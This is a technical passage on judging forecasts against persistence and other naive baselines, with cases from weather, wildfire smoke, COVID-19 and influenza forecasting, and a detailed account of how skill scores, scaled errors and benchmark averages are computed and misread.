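In *Deep Learning Meets Teleconnections*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2025) forecast which of four large-scale pressure patterns would prevail over the North Atlantic and Europe in each of the next six weeks. They tested several machine-learning models on the winters from 2012–13 to 2022–23. They also scored past forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose model calculates the motion of the atmosphere from the laws of physics.

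The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, averaged so that each pattern counts equally. Guessing would score 25%. The logistic regression and the LSTM, a neural network for sequences, received only the patterns of past weeks. The ViT-LSTM also received maps of winds high above the Arctic and of heat radiation from the tropics, which indicates cloud and storms there.

| Week | Persistence | ECMWF model | Logistic regression | LSTM | ViT-LSTM |
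|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1 | 66 | 35.7 | 39 | 28 |
| 2 | 31.7 | 46.1 | 32.5 | 28 | 30 |
| 3 | 25.3 | 36.5 | 26.9 | 22.1 | 31 |
| 4 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 20.5 | 18 | 33 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 29.5 | 16.1 | 21 | 33 |
| 6 | 23.6 | 28.9 | 23.3 | 21 | 30 |

In week one, persistence beat every learned model but lost to the physical model by 12 points. The physical model starts from detailed observations of the whole atmosphere, and a week is too short for its errors to cancel that advantage. The week-one results therefore fit the rule that persistence is hard to beat at short horizons only for the learned models.

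Even there, the loss to persistence reflects the models' weaknesses more than the difficulty of predicting the weather. A logistic regression that receives last week's pattern can represent the rule "same as last week", so it could have matched persistence instead of scoring 18 points lower. The ViT-LSTM was more accurate four weeks ahead than one week ahead, although the atmosphere is surely more predictable next week than next month. It was trained to forecast all six weeks together, which can make the first week's forecast worse, as explained in the section on losing models.

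From week three, persistence was no better than guessing, so beating it at that point proves little. Always forecasting the most common pattern for the date scored about 24 and is a more useful comparison. The ViT-LSTM beat that score by 7 to 9 points from week three onwards. It received data on winds and tropical storms that influence European weather with a delay of weeks, which could explain why these data helped only in the later weeks.

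The best model also changed with the horizon. Among the learned models, the LSTM was best in week one, the logistic regression in week two and the ViT-LSTM after that. The physical model beat all of them for the first three weeks, matched the ViT-LSTM in week four and fell slightly behind it in weeks five and six. Eleven winters is a small sample for judging differences of one to four points, and the physical forecasts stop in 2020, before the test period ends. A forecaster could still reasonably use the physical model for the first weeks and blend in the ViT-LSTM later.

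The crossover also depended on the starting pattern. Persistence kept roughly the same score through all six weeks for the positive phase of the North Atlantic Oscillation, which brings strong westerly winds to Europe, but its score dropped after week two for the other three patterns.

### Wildfire smoke

*Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (Huang, Jiang and Liu, 2026) tests forecasts of fine-particle pollution at 79 monitoring stations in California during wildfires between 2013 and 2025. Each model received the past 48 hourly readings from one station, with no data on wind or fires. Four of the models were pre-trained on large collections of unrelated time series and could forecast a new series without further training. The paper compares them with persistence and with smaller networks trained on other fires in the data.

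| Forecast | Mean absolute error (µg/m³) |
|---|---|
| Persistence | 6.44 |
| Pre-trained models, no further training | 5.56 to 5.92 |
| Best pre-trained model after further training on smoke data | 5.43 |
| Best small network (BiLSTM) | 5.16 |

The pre-trained models beat persistence by 8 to 14 per cent, and the best small network beat it by 20 per cent. These figures average the scores of 6-, 12- and 24-hour forecasts, and each score is itself an average over every hour of the forecast. The first six hours are part of all three forecasts, so they get 58 per cent of the weight, while hours 13 to 24 get only 17 per cent. The models' advantage therefore probably begins well before hour 24. But persistence could win in the first hour or two without changing the ranking, so these averages don't show exactly when the models overtake it.

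Whether a model overtakes persistence can also depend on the error measure. Chronos-2, one of the pre-trained models, beat persistence on absolute error, but a few very large misses made its squared error larger than that of a constant forecast of the average. It may therefore not have beaten persistence on squared error.

The small networks may also look more accurate than they are, because some test hours may have been in the training data. Huang and colleagues kept each fire's data entirely in either the training set or the test set, but one station often served several fires at once, and each hourly reading appears 2.7 times on average under different fires. Any overlap would also make the pre-trained models that received further training look better, but it would not affect persistence or the pre-trained models used as they were.

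### COVID-19 deaths and cases

During the pandemic, dozens of research teams sent weekly forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which shared them with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The hub's baseline was a persistence forecast, with a range based on past weekly changes.

Evaluators used the weighted interval score, where lower is better. Wider ranges raise the score, as do outcomes that fall outside them. For a single-number forecast, the score equals the absolute error.

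Forecasts of deaths fit the rule well. Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 27 sets of forecasts with the baseline from April 2020 to October 2021:

| Horizon | Baseline's score | Best score | Forecasts that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 35.8 | 24.9 | 11 of 27 |
| 4 weeks | 70.1 | 39.9 | 19 of 27 |

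Between one and four weeks ahead, the baseline's score almost doubled, much as the typical error on a random walk would (√4 = 2), while the best score rose by only 60 per cent. Nearly all of the models used case counts, which help predict deaths because people test positive before they die. The baseline also started from an inflated figure whenever a state reported a backlog of old deaths in one week. It repeated that figure for the next four weeks, while most models coped with the backlog.

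Cases had no comparable early signal, and most models did worse than the baseline. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020-2021*, a June 2023 preprint by Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, evaluated forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2021. On average over horizons of one to four weeks, 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline for states, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole.

According to the preprint's abstract, however, most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, while according to its discussion, few did. Seven of 22 is about a third, and 11 is about half. In a further analysis that adjusted for the number of cases and the horizon, 7 of 15 models beat the baseline. None of these is a majority, so "most" is wrong. "Few" is fair for the state forecasts but understates the national results.

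Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, looked only at forecasts of cases four weeks ahead, where, by the rule, models should do best. They compared 51 models with a static baseline (persistence) and a linear baseline that extended the latest trend. According to the published abstract, about two thirds of the models failed to beat the static baseline and one third failed to beat the linear one. In the abstract of the study's 2022 preprint, the shares are reversed, with more than a third failing to beat the static baseline and two thirds failing to beat the linear one.

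Only the published order is possible, because both versions give the static baseline an average error of 48 per cent and the linear one 54 per cent. Any model that beats 48 also beats 54, so at least as many models must fail against the static baseline as against the linear one. The shares are less extreme than either abstract suggests. In the preprint's ranking, 29 of the 51 models (57 per cent) come behind the static baseline and 22 (43 per cent) behind the linear one.

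More than half of the case models had therefore not overtaken persistence even at four weeks. This comparison is rougher than the one by Lopez and colleagues, who adjusted for teams that skipped weeks. The most accurate model in the study by Chharia and colleagues had an error of 5 per cent, but its forecasts ended before the third wave, and it never had to forecast a change of direction.

The results also varied greatly by wave. Only 4 models beat both baselines in the first wave, while 32 did so in the third, when cases fell for much of the time. This is partly because errors were measured as a percentage of the outcome, which makes persistence look worse in a decline than in an equally steep rise. If cases halve, the persistence forecast is 100 per cent too high, but if they double, it is only 50 per cent too low.

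### Influenza

The number of influenza models that beat persistence rose from 6 of 23 in the 2021–22 season to 12 of 18 in 2022–23. These counts come from *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024), which assessed forecasts of weekly US hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead. The totals of 23 and 18 include the persistence baseline itself and an ensemble, the median of the teams' forecasts.

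Part of that improvement came from the season. The 2021–22 evaluation covered a small, late wave, so repeating the last value worked fairly well. In 2022–23, admissions climbed steeply to 26,600 a week in early December and then fell quickly, and the baseline's score was four times as high. In the formula, p was larger, which brings the crossover forward even if the models are no better. MOBS-GLEAM, a model that simulates the spread of infection, went from 2 per cent worse than the baseline to 39 per cent better. The teams had also gained a season of data, and some of them had changed, so the season can't explain all of the improvement.

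More recent results favour the ensemble. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (2026), Frutos, Hines and colleagues report that the ensemble's score for states was lower than the baseline's by 27 per cent in 2022–23, 26 per cent in 2023–24 and 40 per cent in 2024–25. The 2024–25 season had two peaks and rapid changes, which again made persistence easier to beat. However, an ensemble can beat the baseline even when most of its individual models do not, as it did by 18 per cent in 2021–22.

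Models can differ in how their performance against persistence changes with the horizon, even on the same season and the same data. In the 2023–24 results of Meyer and colleagues, described earlier, only LightGBM followed the usual pattern of gaining on persistence as the horizon lengthened. ARIMA with added seasons of data had about the same lead at every horizon. ARIMA without them fell further behind with each added week of horizon, because g was larger than p.

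### Why turning points hurt models more

Neither persistence nor a model can predict the peak of an epidemic. But persistence predicts no change, so when the direction reverses, its error is only the change that occurs. A model that extends the trend is wrong by that change plus the change it predicted. Under the condition given earlier, a model beats persistence only if the product of actual and predicted change is large enough on average, and that product is negative when the trend reverses.

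Suppose weekly admissions are 100, 200, 400, 800, 400, 200 and 100. A growth rule multiplies the latest value by the latest weekly growth factor, once for each week ahead. For every week it can forecast, the mean absolute errors are:

| | One week ahead | Two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 260 | 375 |
| Growth rule | 240 | 1,050 |

One week ahead, the growth rule is exactly right in four weeks out of five. The exception is the week just after the peak, when it forecasts 1,600 and the outcome is 400. That miss makes its MSE 3.5 times that of persistence, although its mean absolute error is slightly lower. Two weeks ahead, the rule squares the growth factor, so at the peak it forecasts 3,200 and the outcome is 200. By mean absolute error, the rule therefore beats persistence at one week but loses to it at two, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

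Something similar happened in 2024–25 to a model that Redman and Mullany (2026) describe in *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*. It fits a linear rule to a short window of recent weeks and runs it forward. For US influenza admissions, it beat the baseline during the first five weeks of the season and again at the end, but it greatly overestimated the peak. Its score for states over the whole season was 191.1, worse than the baseline's 162.8. Another model, CMU-TimeSeries, beat the baseline with a score of 109.0.

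Redman and Mullany then capped each forecast at the highest level of the previous two seasons, and the score fell to 142.5, better than the baseline. The cap was a retrospective test and would be dangerous in practice, because national admissions peaked above 50,000 a week in 2024–25, after peaking below 30,000 in both previous seasons.

The same model also did well at forecasting the share of Canadian laboratory tests that were positive for influenza. The Canadian organizers summarize a season by its median score instead of its mean, so a few weeks of very bad forecasts barely affect the result. The model's overestimates were also smaller there.

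Most models fail less badly. Cramer and colleagues found that forecasts of deaths were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. Persistence has a stronger form of this bias because it predicts no change. A model with the bias can still have a more accurate central forecast than persistence but score worse because its range is too narrow.

For example, suppose the latest count is 600 and the next one is 1,000. The scores below are for normal distributions, using the version of the interval score that covers the whole distribution:

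| Forecast | Centre | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 600 | 250 | 271 |
| Model | 650 | 50 | 322 |
| Model with a wider range | 650 | 250 | 227 |

The model's central forecast is closer to the outcome, but the model scores worse than the baseline because its range is too narrow. Lopez and colleagues give this as the reason the baseline beat many models while COVID-19 cases were rising or falling. At the start of the winter wave in November 2020, even the hub ensemble's 95 per cent ranges for one week ahead contained the outcome less than half the time. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 because the ranges also missed the outcome too often in later surges.

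Influenza forecasts had the same weakness. In the worst weeks of 2022–23, the ensemble's 95 per cent ranges contained the outcome in only 29 per cent of places one week ahead and 15 per cent four weeks ahead. Wider ranges would contain the outcome more often, but a very wide range does little to help a hospital decide how many beds to staff.

A good forecast would be most valuable at turning points, but Cramer and colleagues warn that judging models only on weeks chosen afterwards can reward those that regularly predict extreme changes, including when none occur. In the seven-week example, a rule that always forecasts a halving would have been exactly right in the week after the peak. It would also have forecast 100 admissions for the third week, when there were 400, and 200 for the fourth, when there were 800.

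## What a skill score says and how it is computed

A skill score is the share of a reference forecast's error that another forecast removes. If persistence misses by 4 degrees on average and a model misses by 3, the model removes a quarter of the error and has a skill score of 0.25. The general formula is

skill = (score of the forecast − score of the reference) / (score of a perfect forecast − score of the reference).

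The formula works for any measure with a known perfect score, including measures where higher is better. In the test on European winter weather, persistence scored 54.1 per cent in week one and the ECMWF's physical model scored 66 per cent. Against persistence, the physical model's skill was (66 − 54.1)/(100 − 54.1), or 0.26. Against guessing, which scores 25 per cent, its skill was 0.55.

A perfect forecast has no error, so for the MSE, RMSE or MAE the formula shortens to

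skill = 1 − (error of the forecast) / (error of the reference).

### Range, asymmetry and bias

A skill score can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. A model with half the error of persistence scores 0.5, and one with double the error scores −1. The score is 0.9 for a tenth of the error and −9 for ten times the error. If a model has skill S against persistence, persistence has skill −S/(1 − S) against the model.

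The asymmetry also biases the score in small samples. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, takes two equally good forecasts with independent, normally distributed errors. Over N outcomes, the expected MSE skill of one against the other is

1 − N/(N − 2) = −2/(N − 2).

That is −0.25 for 10 outcomes and −0.02 for 102. The value is the same whichever forecast serves as the reference, so on average each looks worse when measured against the other. This is because the ratio of errors can become very large when the reference happens to do very well, but can only fall towards zero when it does badly.

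In comparisons with persistence the bias is usually smaller, because many of the same unexpected changes cause errors in both forecasts. If their errors have correlation r, the bias is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19 per cent of it. Wheatcroft prefers to report the difference between the two errors, which has no such bias. But a difference keeps its units, so it is hard to interpret for a reader who doesn't know whether 5 index points is a lot.

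### The number depends on the error measure

Suppose a model's RMSE is 10 per cent lower than that of persistence. Its MSE is then 0.9² = 0.81 times as large, a reduction of 19 per cent. In general,

skill by MSE = 1 − (1 − skill by RMSE)².

| Skill by RMSE | −1.00 | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill by MSE | −3.00 | −0.21 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

For small gains, switching from RMSE to MSE nearly doubles the score without any change in the forecasts.

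No such conversion exists for the MAE, and skill scores based on the MAE and the MSE can even have opposite signs. Suppose persistence always misses by 2, while a model misses by 1 nine times out of ten and by 8 the tenth time. The model's MAE is 1.7, so its MAE skill is 0.15. Its MSE is 7.3, against 4 for persistence, so its MSE skill is −0.83.

A model trained on absolute errors also has an advantage when forecasts are compared on the MAE, since it learns to forecast the median instead of the mean. In *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) object to researchers training only their own method on absolute errors, training all the competitors on squared errors, and then comparing them on the MAE.

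The choice of error measure can also change how models rank, so a skill score is not much use unless the measure is stated. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compares models on 100 forecasting tasks, with a seasonal naive forecast as the reference. The pre-trained model Chronos-2 had a skill score of 47.3 per cent on the whole probability distribution and 35.5 per cent on the central forecast alone. TFT, a neural network, scored higher than the decision-tree model CatBoost on the distribution (32.2 against 23.0 per cent) but lower on the central forecast (20.5 against 23.7 per cent).

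### Ratios, Theil's U and Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency

Several fields have their own measures that compare a forecast with a simple one, but only some of these are skill scores in another form.

| Measure | Formula | Score of persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Theil's U (usual version) | RMSE / RMSE of persistence | 1 |
| Relative MAE | MAE / MAE of persistence on the same outcomes | 1 |
| Relative weighted interval score | interval score / baseline's interval score | 1, if it is the baseline |
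| Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) | 1 − MSE / variance of the outcomes | 2ρ(h) − 1 on a stationary series |
| Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) | MAE / MAE of one-step persistence on the training data | about √h on a random walk |

Subtracting Theil's U, the relative MAE or the relative interval score from 1 gives a skill score against persistence. For CMU-TimeSeries in the 2024–25 influenza season, the ratio was 109.0/162.8 = 0.67, so its skill score was 0.33.

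Epidemic forecasters often calculate the ratio indirectly, because teams skip weeks. They compute a ratio for each pair of models over the weeks that both forecast, take the geometric mean of each model's ratios, and divide it by the baseline's geometric mean. The result therefore depends slightly on which other models took part.

Before Theil's U is converted to a skill score, it is necessary to check which version was reported, because the economist Henri Theil proposed two coefficients under that name. Persistence scores 1 on only one of them. The other divides the RMSE by the sum of the root mean squares of the forecasts and the outcomes, and lies between 0 and 1. For a share index near 5,000, an RMSE of 50 points gives a value of about 0.005 on this second version, which looks excellent but is almost no evidence of skill.

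The NSE, which hydrologists use, is a skill score with a different reference: the average of the outcomes in the test period. It is the same formula as the R² of the section on prices. To convert it, note that 1 − NSE is the model's MSE divided by the variance of the outcomes. The same holds for persistence, and the variance cancels when one divides the two:

skill against persistence = 1 − (1 − NSE) / (1 − NSE of persistence).

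The two rivers in the previous section show how much this can matter. The rainfall model had an MSE of 0.2σ² on both, giving an NSE of 0.8, which hydrologists would usually consider good. One day ahead, persistence has an NSE of 0.21 on the river with a 2-day storage time and 0.96 on the river with a 50-day storage time. The model's skill against persistence is therefore 0.75 on the first river and about −4 on the second.

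A strong baseline also magnifies small differences, because a change in NSE gets divided by 1 − NSE of persistence:

| NSE of persistence | Skill of a model whose NSE is 0.01 higher |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 |

Rounding errors grow in the same way. If a paper gives an NSE of 0.97 for its model and 0.96 for persistence, the skill could be anything from 0 to 0.44. In the S&P 500 test, the R² was 0.994 for the best network design and 0.995 for persistence, which implies a skill of −0.20. The correct skill, calculated from the RMSEs of 53.97 and 53.16, is −0.03.

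### Mean absolute scaled error

The MASE resembles a relative MAE but divides the forecast's MAE by the MAE of one-step persistence on the training data. For seasonal data, it divides by the training MAE of a seasonal naive forecast instead. This puts errors from different series on a common scale, and the denominator stays the same at every horizon.

You therefore can't tell whether a model beat persistence from whether its MASE is above or below 1. On a random walk, persistence errors grow with the square root of the horizon, so persistence itself has a MASE of about √h at horizon h, or about 3 at horizon 9. A model with a MASE of 2.4 at that horizon has a skill of about 1 − 2.4/3 = 0.2. If the MASE is averaged over horizons 1 to 9, persistence scores about 2.1.

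The opposite mistake can occur when the test period is calmer than the training period. Suppose daily changes averaged 10 units in training and 5 in the test. One-step persistence then has a MASE of 0.5, and a model with a MASE of 0.6 has a mean absolute error 20 per cent larger than that of persistence.

Papers sometimes blur the distinction between the MASE and a relative MAE. *Zeus* (2026), which presents a pre-trained forecasting model, gives the MASE as the model's MAE divided by that of the seasonal naive forecast. That is the formula for a relative MAE. An easy fix is to divide the model's MASE by the MASE of persistence on the same test, since the scale then cancels.

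Scaled errors are comparable only if every forecast's errors are divided by the same scale. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) describes a mistake in its own use of the squared-error version of the MASE. It divided the errors of most methods by the seasonal naive forecast's RMSE, but divided those of one blended forecast by the seasonal naive forecast's MAE, which is smaller. For normally distributed errors, that difference alone makes a forecast look 25 per cent worse. The blend seemed substantially worse than doing nothing, with a very large test statistic, but correcting the scale reversed the finding.

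### Averaging over sites and series

Suppose a forecaster tests a model at two sites:

| | MSE of the model | MSE of persistence | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Site B | 3 | 1 | −2.00 |
| Mean of the two skill scores | | | −0.75 |
| Pooled errors | 53 | 101 | 0.475 |
| Geometric mean of the two error ratios | | | −0.22 |

All of these summaries are arithmetically correct. The pooled score gives the share of the total squared error that the model removed, which is the relevant quantity if an error of a given size is equally harmful at either site. It equals a mean of the sites' skill scores, weighted by the error of persistence at each site, so site B has little effect on it. Pooling makes sense only when the sites share a unit. If the forecaster recorded site B in units a tenth the size, its MSEs would become 300 and 100, and the pooled skill would fall to −0.75.

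The mean of the skill scores counts both sites equally, but a single score with a small denominator can dominate it. Averages over days have the same problem. Suppose a naive forecast misses by 10 on nine days and by 0.1 on a calm tenth day, while a model misses by 5 every day. The mean of the ten daily skill scores is −4.45. Averaging the errors before dividing gives 0.45, which describes the model's performance much more fairly. For this reason, *EnergyBench* (2026), a benchmark of day-ahead forecasts for European power markets, averages errors before dividing.

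Many benchmarks use the geometric mean to combine error ratios across series with different units. For n series, this is the nth root of the product of the n ratios. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the curves of AI training runs, gives the example of ratios of 0.25 and 1.5. Their geometric mean is √(0.25 × 1.5) = 0.61, so the skill is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39.

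The geometric mean removes the asymmetry of the skill score. If a model halves the error of persistence on one series and doubles it on another, the ordinary mean of the two error ratios is 1.25, so the model looks 25 per cent worse than persistence. With the two forecasts swapped, persistence looks 25 per cent worse than the model. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. Shchur and colleagues point out that the geometric mean also makes the ranking of models independent of the reference, because changing the reference multiplies every model's result by the same number.

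The geometric mean can be pulled down sharply by one very small error ratio. If a model has 10 per cent more error than persistence on nine series and a hundredth of persistence's error on the tenth, the geometric mean of the ratios is 0.69. The model gets a skill score of 0.31 even though it did worse than persistence on nine of the ten series. Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, which reduces the effect of more extreme ratios but doesn't change the result in this example.

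An error ratio is undefined when the reference forecast has no error. In 17 of the 150 reinforcement-learning runs in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, the series stayed at its last observed value, so persistence was exactly right. The paper excludes these runs for every method. Such exclusions are hard to avoid with ratios, but they remove the cases in which persistence can't be beaten, so readers should know how many there were.

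Some evaluators avoid ratios by counting wins or averaging the models' ranks instead. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) warn in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* that these methods can select the wrong model when scores are skewed. For example, suppose many products each sell nothing on 60 per cent of days and ten units on the other 40 per cent, and the test covers one day per product. A forecast of zero beats a forecast of four for 60 per cent of the products, but its MSE is 40, compared with 24 for the forecast of four.

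Corani and colleagues recommend averaging scaled scores across series, and find that the choice of method matters less as each series' test period gets longer. Their objection probably also applies to the geometric mean, which gives large errors less weight because it averages the logarithms of errors. Since no summary suits every purpose, a table of results by series lets readers choose their own.

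### How benchmarks of time-series models calculate skill

Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-Eval*, introduced what *t0* (2026), a report on another pre-trained model, calls the standard benchmark for such models. It has 97 tasks, each combining a dataset, a sampling frequency and a range of horizons. The current scoring, as *t0* describes it, has several steps:

1. Calculate the model's MASE on each task.
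2. Divide it by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE on the same task.
3. Take the geometric mean of the 97 ratios.

The benchmark does the same with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the absolute error to a whole probability distribution. Among the pre-trained models that *t0* compares, TimesFM-3.0 scored best, with 0.667 on the MASE and 0.456 on the CRPS, or skill scores of 33 and 54 per cent.

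The division in the second step is necessary because the seasonal naive forecast's own MASE is rarely 1. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), it ranged from 1.1 to 3.9 across eight groups of short-horizon test series. After the division, the seasonal naive forecast scores exactly 1, so a leaderboard's "MASE" of 0.667 is an error ratio, unlike a MASE in the original sense.

The fev-bench skill score is 1 minus a geometric mean of the same kind, and TimesFM-3.0 led there too, with 48.7 per cent. If a model fails on a task, fev-bench substitutes the seasonal naive forecast's result. If the model's developers report that they trained it on the task's data, fev-bench uses the result of an older model, Chronos-Bolt, instead. One of the models in *t0* scored 42.2 per cent under this rule and would have scored 42.9 per cent with its own forecasts.

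None of these figures measures skill against persistence. In the original GIFT-Eval results, persistence had a CRPS 1.20 times that of the seasonal naive forecast on short horizons and 2.11 times on long ones. The best long-horizon model had a CRPS 0.437 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, a skill of 56 per cent. Its skill against persistence was roughly 1 − 0.437/2.11, or 79 per cent. On sales data, persistence had a lower CRPS than the seasonal naive forecast, so a model's skill against persistence is lower than its skill against the seasonal naive forecast.

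*WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses the same geometric-mean formula with persistence as the reference. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026) takes the ordinary mean of skill scores over 14 datasets, so one very poor score affects the result more than it would under the geometric-mean formula.

### Skill that comes from pooling climates

When the reference is a long-run average, pooling data from places with different climates can give a positive skill score to forecasts that have no skill. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where nobody can predict the weather, so the best forecast is each island's own climate. Temperatures average +α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The forecasters give the probability that the temperature will be above zero.

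The Brier score, a common measure for such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the evaluator pools the islands, the event happens half the time, so the reference is a constant probability of 0.5, with a Brier score of 0.25. With α = 1, the islands' true probabilities are 0.84 and 0.16, and forecasting them gives a Brier score of 0.13 and an apparent skill of 0.47. With α = 2, the apparent skill is 0.91, even though nobody can predict anything beyond each island's climate in either case.

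The NSE has the same problem. If two weather stations have average temperatures of 10 and 30 degrees and a variance of 25 each, the variance of the combined data is 125, so forecasting each station's own average gives an NSE of 0.8. Using persistence as the reference avoids this, because persistence repeats each station's own last value and so already reflects the difference between stations.

Pooling also gives more weight to places with more variable weather, whatever the reference. Hamill and Juras give another example in which forecasts are worthless on one island and good on the other. Their measure is the equitable threat score, which is 1 for perfect yes-or-no forecasts and about 0 for random ones. The forecasts score 0.00 and 0.53 on the separate islands but 0.50 when pooled, because the event is much more common on the island with good forecasts.

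The effect is large in real data. Hamill and Juras examined 25 winters of forecasts of at least 5 millimetres of rain in a day across the United States. The score was 0.415 when they pooled the forecasts over the whole country, but about 0.28 when they calculated it separately for six groups of places with similar rain frequency and averaged the results.

They recommend scoring each climate separately or defining the event relative to local conditions, such as "warmer than the local median". Separate scores bring back the small denominators and noisy ratios described above, especially in short tests. They also recommend running a climatology forecast through the whole calculation to check that its skill comes out as zero, which takes almost no effort.

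### Skill and predictability

The common formula assumes that a perfect forecast has no error, which no forecaster can achieve for weather or prices. Liu and colleagues go back to the general formula and put in the error of the best forecast that is actually possible. Write F for the forecast's error, R for the reference's and B for the best possible. Then

true skill = (R − F) / (R − B),

predictability = (R − B) / R = 1 − B/R.

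Multiplying the two cancels R − B and leaves (R − F)/R, the usual skill score:

usual skill score = true skill × predictability.

Two places can therefore have different scores even if their forecasters are equally good. Suppose the reference forecast has an error of 100 in both places, and the lowest possible error is 40 in one and 70 in the other. A forecaster who achieves half of the possible improvement has an error of 70 in the first and 85 in the second. The usual scores are 0.30 and 0.15, although the true skill is 0.5 in both.

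For the autoregression with φ = 0.95, the best possible one-step forecast reduces the MSE of persistence by 2.5 per cent, so predictability relative to persistence is 0.025. A model with a skill score of 0.02 has therefore achieved 80 per cent of the possible improvement, even though its score looks negligible. On a random walk, persistence is the best possible forecast from the series' past, so predictability is zero and true skill is 0/0, which is undefined.

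Liu and colleagues mapped the predictability of sunlight across the United States. They measured error with RMSE and used damped persistence of the share of clear-sky sunlight as the reference forecast. Most values were between about 0.3 and 0.6, so the usual score was well below the true one everywhere. Predictability was higher six hours ahead than one hour or three days ahead, because the reference forecast's error rises quickly in the first hours and then levels off, while the best possible error keeps rising slowly. Sunny regions such as California were not always more predictable than cloudy ones, because the reference forecast is also very accurate under clear skies.

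True skill is sensitive to the best possible error, which Liu and colleagues had to estimate with an imperfect weather model. If the reference has an error of 100 and the forecast 70, true skill is 0.50 when the best possible error is 40, but 0.75 when it is 60. A different method with better data could have an error below the estimated limit, which would give a "true skill" above 1. The usual score has the advantage of using only measured errors, and Liu and colleagues accept it for comparing models at the same place over the same period.

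Wheatcroft makes a similar criticism but is more pessimistic about fixing the problem, arguing that nobody can expect to know how well a perfect probability forecast would score. For some measures, the perfect score is not finite. One example is the ignorance score, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the outcome, and which has no lower limit for a continuous quantity. The difference between two ignorance scores still has a clear meaning. A difference of one bit means that the better forecast gave the outcomes twice the density, on geometric average.

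### When honest probabilities score worse

A score for probability forecasts is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by stating what they believe. The Brier score is proper, but the average absolute difference between probability and outcome is not. Lower is better on both. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70 per cent expects an absolute difference of 0.42 if they say 70 per cent, but only 0.30 if they say rain is certain. Their expected Brier score is 0.21 if they say 70 per cent and 0.30 if they say rain is certain.

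A skill score built from a proper score is often not proper itself, as Jolliffe and Stephenson explain in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. If the reference's score is a constant fixed in advance, dividing by it keeps the score proper. If the denominator depends on the outcomes, the skill score can stop being proper, because a miss is penalized less when the reference also does badly.

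The effect is severe if someone calculates a skill score for each forecast and averages them. If the reference always gives rain a probability of 0.2, its Brier score is 0.64 when it rains and 0.04 when it stays dry, so an error on a dry day counts sixteen times as much as the same error on a rainy day. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50 per cent has an expected skill of −2.3 if they forecast 50 per cent, and 0.26 if they forecast 6 per cent.

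Dividing total scores over a long test almost removes the incentive to state a probability other than the one the forecaster believes. The reference is often the frequency of rain in the test period itself. If it has rained on two of the first nine days and the forecaster believes the chance of rain on the tenth is 50 per cent, the best probability to state is 43 per cent. If it has rained on 20 of the first 99 days and the forecaster believes the same about the hundredth, it is 49 per cent. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that this skill score becomes proper only in the limit of a very large sample.

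Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that no proper score computed in the usual way, by averaging a separate score for each forecast, can give all unskilled forecasts the same expected result. Suppose rain falls on half of all days, independently of the day before. Always forecasting a 50 per cent chance of rain gives an expected Brier score of 0.25. Tossing a coin to choose between certain rain and certain dryness gives 0.50, as does persistence. A model with a Brier score of 0.30 therefore has a skill of 0.40 against persistence but −0.20 against the constant 50 per cent forecast. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest crediting a model with skill only if it beats the best unskilled forecast, which here is the constant one.

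## Choosing the reference forecast

Forecasters generally agree that the reference should be the most accurate naive forecast available, because a weaker one inflates a model's skill score. For example, if the reference repeats noon's sunlight at 6 p.m., a forecast that accounts only for the setting sun will get a high skill score without any information about clouds.

When two models forecast the same outcomes, changing the reference never changes which has the smaller error, but it changes the size of their scores and can determine whether a model appears to have any skill.

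### Damped persistence as a yardstick

Most evaluators have used either climatology or persistence as the reference. In *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, Murphy applied the principle of using the most accurate naive forecast to damped persistence, the weighted blend of the two. Because the blend is more accurate than either part, forecasts get lower skill scores when judged against it, and Murphy expected the scores of many operational weather forecasts to fall if meteorologists adopted it.

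The fall depends on the autocorrelation. Suppose a forecaster issues damped persistence and an evaluator scores it against each of its parts. By the formulas given earlier, its skill by mean squared error (MSE) is ρ(h)² against climatology and (1 − ρ(h))/2 against persistence:

| Autocorrelation | Skill of the blend against climatology | Skill of the blend against persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
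| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.05 |

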